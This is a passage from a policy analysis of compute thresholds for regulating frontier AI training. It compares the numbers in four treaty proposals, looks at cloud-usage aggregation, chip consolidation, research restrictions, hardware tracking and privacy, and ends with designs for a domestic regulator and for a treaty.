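| Fraction of the largest run | Growth at the frontier | Developers can't be sure in advance that a run will be covered | A dangerous model drops out because someone trained a much larger one |

Scheduled threshold cuts depend on an accurate estimate of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Suppose a capability initially needs 10^26 FLOP, and a law sets the threshold there and cuts it to a third of its previous value each year. If the compute needed actually falls tenfold each year, then after three years the threshold is 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP but the capability needs only 10^23, so the threshold is 37 times too high.

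A regulator who relies on reviews can allow for the delay by setting the threshold below the compute used for the smallest model known to have the capability. It should be lower by a factor of *r*^*d*, where *r* is the factor by which the compute needed falls each year and *d* is the time in years until the next revised threshold takes effect. If the smallest such model took 4 × 10^25 FLOP and *r* is 10, a regulator who can act within six months should set the threshold at about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. One who needs a year should set it at 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would subject more developers to regulation.

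A relative threshold needs a rule that models stay covered once they qualify. Otherwise, a single training run of 10^28 FLOP would raise the threshold to 10^27 FLOP and exempt every current model whose training compute has been publicly estimated.

### The numbers in four treaty proposals

Treaty proposals go further and would ban some runs. Koopmanschap and Barten found figures in four of the eight proposals they compared. The table converts speeds to H100s at 16-bit precision, and its last column assumes 40% utilisation.

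| Proposal | Runs banned above | Runs licensed or monitored above | Clusters banned above | Clusters licensed or monitored above | Time for the largest uncontrolled cluster to reach the lower run limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP | none given | 16 H100s | 18 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given | none given | not applicable |
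| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) | 10^17 FLOP/s (100 H100s) | 8 years |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) | 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) | 10 months |

Sixteen H100s would need five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the threshold at which Scher and colleagues would ban runs. With 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation they would need two years, which is about the longest run anyone would plan even under a treaty that slows progress. The cluster limit therefore prevents banned runs reasonably well, if nobody combines several small clusters.

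An unmonitored cluster could pass both of the proposal's lower limits. It could reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 18 days and the post-training ban's threshold of 10^23 FLOP in six months, or in a week and about ten weeks under the faster assumptions. Inspectors could enforce the two limits at monitored sites, but elsewhere they would have to trust declarations or find other evidence.

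Miotti and colleagues' numbers are more consistent with each other than Aguirre's, since nobody would run a 100-chip cluster for eight years to avoid a licence. Under Aguirre's numbers, a cluster just below the licensing limit reaches the licensing threshold for training runs in only ten months, or five with 8-bit training.

The bans also differ greatly in what they would stop. Grok 4's training run, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would be legal under the proposals from Miotti and colleagues and from Aguirre. Al Ramiah and colleagues would forbid a run that size but allow DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's, at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues would forbid both.

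The cluster bans are stricter than the run bans proposed alongside them. Aguirre's ceiling equals the largest cluster in the world in September 2024, and Miotti and colleagues' is below the 16,384 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The owners of today's largest sites would have to split them up or switch off most of the chips. A group of small clusters that regularly exchange data is a sign that a cluster limit is failing, because methods for training over slow links make the boundary between clusters less meaningful. The American executive order counted chips as a cluster only if their network connections were faster than 100 gigabits a second, and a rule written today should not depend on connection speed.

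### Adding up small users and concentrating the chips

A limit on each cluster or cloud contract works only if someone adds up the compute used across all of them. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that training BLOOM, a 2022 language model, could be divided into 58 jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. Banks face the same problem with customers who split large payments, and governments require banks to verify their customers' identities.

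Cloud companies could likewise keep a running total of chip-hours for each customer, with warnings at set fractions of the legal threshold. They would not need to read the customer's code or data. Most of this information already exists in billing records, so the main added work is exchanging totals securely between competing companies. This would close the gap for rented chips but not for chips that a developer owns. The regulator should worry if many customers stop just short of a warning level.

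Scher and colleagues propose consolidation, in which owners would move the chips they already have into monitored facilities. Theirs is the only proposal in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison to include this step. Inspectors could then watch chips of any age or make, switch off equipment whose use they can't verify, and keep checking that it stays off. Consolidation can therefore cover chips that lack the hardware mechanism without waiting for a new one.

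The burden falls mainly on small owners. Universities, hospitals and start-ups would lose direct control of their machines, and some would have to send confidential data to a shared site. Smaller owners outside China held nearly 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so moving the chips would be a very large job. Concentrating chips also makes each site more valuable to a thief, a saboteur or a government that decides to leave the treaty. If inspectors keep finding clusters above the limit after the deadline for moving them, the declarations were incomplete and the search has to continue.

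### Restricting research

All the rules so far are meant to keep up with the falling compute requirement. A government could also try to slow the fall by restricting the publication of better methods or the research itself.

If publication restrictions mean that a covert group gets every new method *L* years late, the group can perform a dangerous run *L* years later than it otherwise would. The compute it needs still falls at the same rate. For the group with 1,000 uncovered chips and a capability that needs 10^27 FLOP today, a one-year embargo lengthens the wait from 1.9 years to 2.9 at *r* = 10. Restricting the research itself could add more time, but it is much harder.

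Enforcement is the most serious practical objection. Many useful ideas need only a few chips to develop, so inspectors could not find much of the work by looking for large clusters and would have to watch people instead. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include monitoring where AI researchers work. A separate problem is that an embargo would mostly bind academics and developers of open models, because leading companies already keep many of their best methods secret. It would also do nothing about distillation.

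Restricting research on methods that save compute could do a lot of harm to science. These methods also save electricity and let universities train their own models, and safety researchers use them too. Someone would have to decide which papers count as dangerous, often before anyone knows whether an idea works at scale. If only one country stopped the research, it would also fall behind those that continued.

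Governments have restricted knowledge before, with mixed results. In 1979 the United States went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. A judge blocked the article, but the government dropped the case six months later, after similar information had appeared elsewhere. The state had censored a journalist who worked from public sources, and it still failed to keep the information secret.

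Supporters can reply that the restrictions would directly affect only the few people with the skills to advance AI research. They can also point out that weapons scientists already accept secrecy, but those scientists chose classified jobs, and a ban would apply to people who never agreed to one. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how much research bans would slow the decline. For a domestic regulator, the evidence justifies little more than a voluntary delay among leading companies. The case for a ban is stronger inside a treaty that halts large runs, because such a treaty can't last long if *r* stays near 10.

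Either kind of restriction needs a test of whether it works. Each year, a public laboratory could try to reproduce the same older capability with as little compute as possible, using methods available to outsiders. If the compute it needs keeps falling as fast as before the restriction, the restriction is creating burdens without slowing the decline.

### Acting while few companies make the chips

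Ansari expects the mechanisms a treaty needs most to take six to eight years or more to develop and deploy. During that time chip manufacturing may spread to more companies and countries, and a government can require a mechanism in new chips only while it has influence over the factories. This is the best argument for requiring mechanisms before anyone agrees on how to use them. Doing so wastes some engineering and makes chips slightly more expensive if the agreement never comes, whereas an agreement reached when chips lack the mechanism would face a delay of years. If chips ship with features that outsiders have never managed to test, an early mandate is failing.

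The supply chain for AI chips is unusually narrow at present. Many steps in making them have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, whereas each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024).

Production controls can mean tracking each chip from the factory, limiting how many chips a factory makes, or closing factories that refuse inspection. Six of the eight treaty proposals include tracking, but only those by Scher and colleagues and Al Ramiah and colleagues cap production. Tracking closes the gap for future chips at little cost to their buyers. A cap also limits how many chips can go missing, but it makes computing more expensive for everyone, including people with no interest in frontier AI.

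Memory sales provide a check on the tracking. If each accelerator uses eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory and the memory makers have sold 8.4 million stacks, there should be about 1.05 million accelerators. If the registry lists only a million, 50,000 are unaccounted for. Defective parts and unsold stock would explain some of that gap, so the check can reveal a large diversion but not a small one.

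Strict controls can also weaken the influence they depend on. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which overly strict export controls speed up the growth of a rival's own chip industry, while lax ones encourage evasion. Analysts disagree about how close China is to making competitive chips without foreign equipment. The clearest sign that the opportunity for hardware-based governance is shrinking would be a growing share of new accelerators coming from factories outside the scheme.

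### Sovereignty, privacy and abuse of power

Countries that import chips have good reason to distrust a mechanism that lets another government switch those chips off. Because American companies design most advanced chips, a remote off-switch would give the United States power over other countries' hospitals, banks and armies. Ansari considers this objection political, so better engineering alone can't answer it. Petrie and colleagues themselves doubted that fully automatic checks on each device would be feasible, partly because states would see them as violating their sovereignty.

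One reply is to require signatures from several governments before anyone can disable a chip. That would stop one state from acting alone, but a group of allies could still act together. Nobody has implemented a detailed design. A simpler reply is to leave out the off-switch. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites with the consent of member states and cannot shut down a reactor remotely. Signed reports and inspections are enough for a scheme that only has to detect large runs, and more states would probably accept them.

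Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement under which only states with certified rules on frontier AI could import the most advanced chips. Access to these chips would give governments a reason to join, as access to civilian nuclear technology did for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The restriction would also put pressure on countries that stay out, but only those that can't make or smuggle in enough chips.

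Privacy is easier to protect, because a regulator needs very little information to check a run limit. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that is busy with other work can't answer in time, so the auditor learns whether it is in use but nothing about the computation. But totals and timing can still reveal a company's plans to a competitor. More ambitious rules also weaken privacy, because telling post-training from ordinary use, or tracing a student model to its teacher, requires records of the software and data.

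The worry about abuse of power grows as the threshold falls. A rule for runs above 10^26 FLOP affects a handful of rich companies, but more than 200 models had passed 10^23 FLOP when *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* appeared, many of them from organisations without a legal department. Large companies could press for rules that only they can afford to follow, and an authoritarian government could use a chip registry to find and shut down its critics' computers. Ansari cites a warning that lowering thresholds to catch small dangerous models would disrupt much harmless academic and business work.

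Some safeguards are easy to adopt. One agency can keep the registry while another holds the power to stop a run, courts can review refusals, and the law can make its lowest tier expire unless the legislature renews it. These safeguards would protect people in countries with independent courts but offer little protection elsewhere. That is a reason to minimize the information that chips report in every country.

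### A design for a domestic regulator

If a regulator has authority over the developers and cloud companies in its territory and mainly wants to oversee frontier AI, it can start with existing tools.

1. **Full duties for runs above a tenth of the largest known run.** With Grok 4 as the largest, that is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 4,000 H100-years. The regulator publishes the number each January, and models that have qualified stay covered. It should expect about 15 new models a year.
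2. **Notification and a standard set of capability tests above 10^25 FLOP.** The regulator reviews this number every six months. If a smaller model passes a test for a listed dangerous capability, the number falls to about a third of that model's compute, which is the six-month margin at *r* = 10.
3. **Reports from cloud companies on any customer who reaches 3.5 million H100-hours in a year.** That is half of what a run of 10^25 FLOP takes. The companies pool their totals, so that splitting a run between them doesn't hide it. The trigger falls whenever the second number does.
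4. **Registration for anyone who operates more than 100 H100-equivalents**, counting all their sites together and including gaming cards in data centres.
5. **A requirement that new accelerators support signed usage reports** once manufacturers can supply them. Until then the regulator relies on bills, meters and visits.

The first rule follows the frontier and the second the falling compute requirement. The other three let the regulator see undeclared runs. Companies outside the top tier would only have to register, submit notifications and run standard tests, while most of the regulator's evaluators would work on the 15 or so leading models.

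More than 35 new models a year in the top tier would mean that the industry is less concentrated than Kumar and Manning expected, and the fraction should rise. If capable models repeatedly appeared below the second threshold, that would mean either that *r* is above 10 or that distillation accounts for most of their capability. If distillation is the cause, requiring tests of any model distilled from a top-tier model would help more than lowering the threshold.

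### A design for a treaty

Rules are harder to set in a treaty between rival states, because the treaty has to enforce a fixed limit and changing its numbers requires everyone's consent. Suppose the parties want to prevent a capability that needs 10^27 FLOP today, the illustrative figure from earlier, and want the treaty to last five years. How large a group of chips they can safely miss depends almost entirely on software progress.

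| Yearly fall in compute needed | FLOP needed after five years | H100s for a year-long run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.3 × 10^26 | 10,500 |
| 3 times | 4 × 10^24 | 330 |
| 10 times | 10^22 | 1 |

If the compute threshold falls by a factor of 1.5 a year, satellites could find any site that mattered, provided its owner wasn't hiding it. But if it falls by a factor of 10 a year, no limit on clusters could work for five years. The parties should therefore agree on how to handle research before they negotiate chip counts.

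If the parties expect to hold *r* to 3, Scher and colleagues' numbers fit fairly well. A ban at 10^24 FLOP is a quarter of what the capability would need in the fifth year, and a group would have to combine about 20 unmonitored clusters of 16 H100s to reach that capability. A ban at 10^25 would be too high after 4.2 years, and one at 10^27 would be too high from the first day. Without research restrictions, the parties should plan for three years at most, because by then the capability would need only 10^24 FLOP.

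The treaty would start with declarations and a census, and owners would move every cluster above the size limit into a monitored site. For most of the five years, the parties would verify compliance with inspectors, cameras and power meters, because new mechanisms would arrive too late to replace them. The parties would also track chips from the factory and stop production wherever they can't track them. A registry can't be accurate to within 330 chips when manufacturers sell tens of millions of H100-equivalents a year, so the parties would probably also need a production cap.

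The parties could add the rest in Belfield's phases, starting with unique chip identities, then a chain of custody with random audits, and later on-chip features. Each side would keep its own copy of the registry, and disabling any chip would require signatures from both. Because either side could block a revision, the treaty should schedule its cuts in advance and let the parties suspend a cut only if both agree.

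The treaty design is much more burdensome than the domestic one. The parties would give up new frontier models, anyone with more than 16 H100s would have to accept monitoring, and some researchers would have to stop their work. The parties should watch for an undeclared cluster of more than a few dozen chips, a gap between memory sales and registered accelerators that inspectors can't explain, and a yearly reproduction test in which the compute needed falls by more than a factor of three. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should happen after a violation, but a treaty has to settle it. It should state how quickly inspectors must get into a suspected site, and when the other parties may stop chip deliveries or resume their own training.
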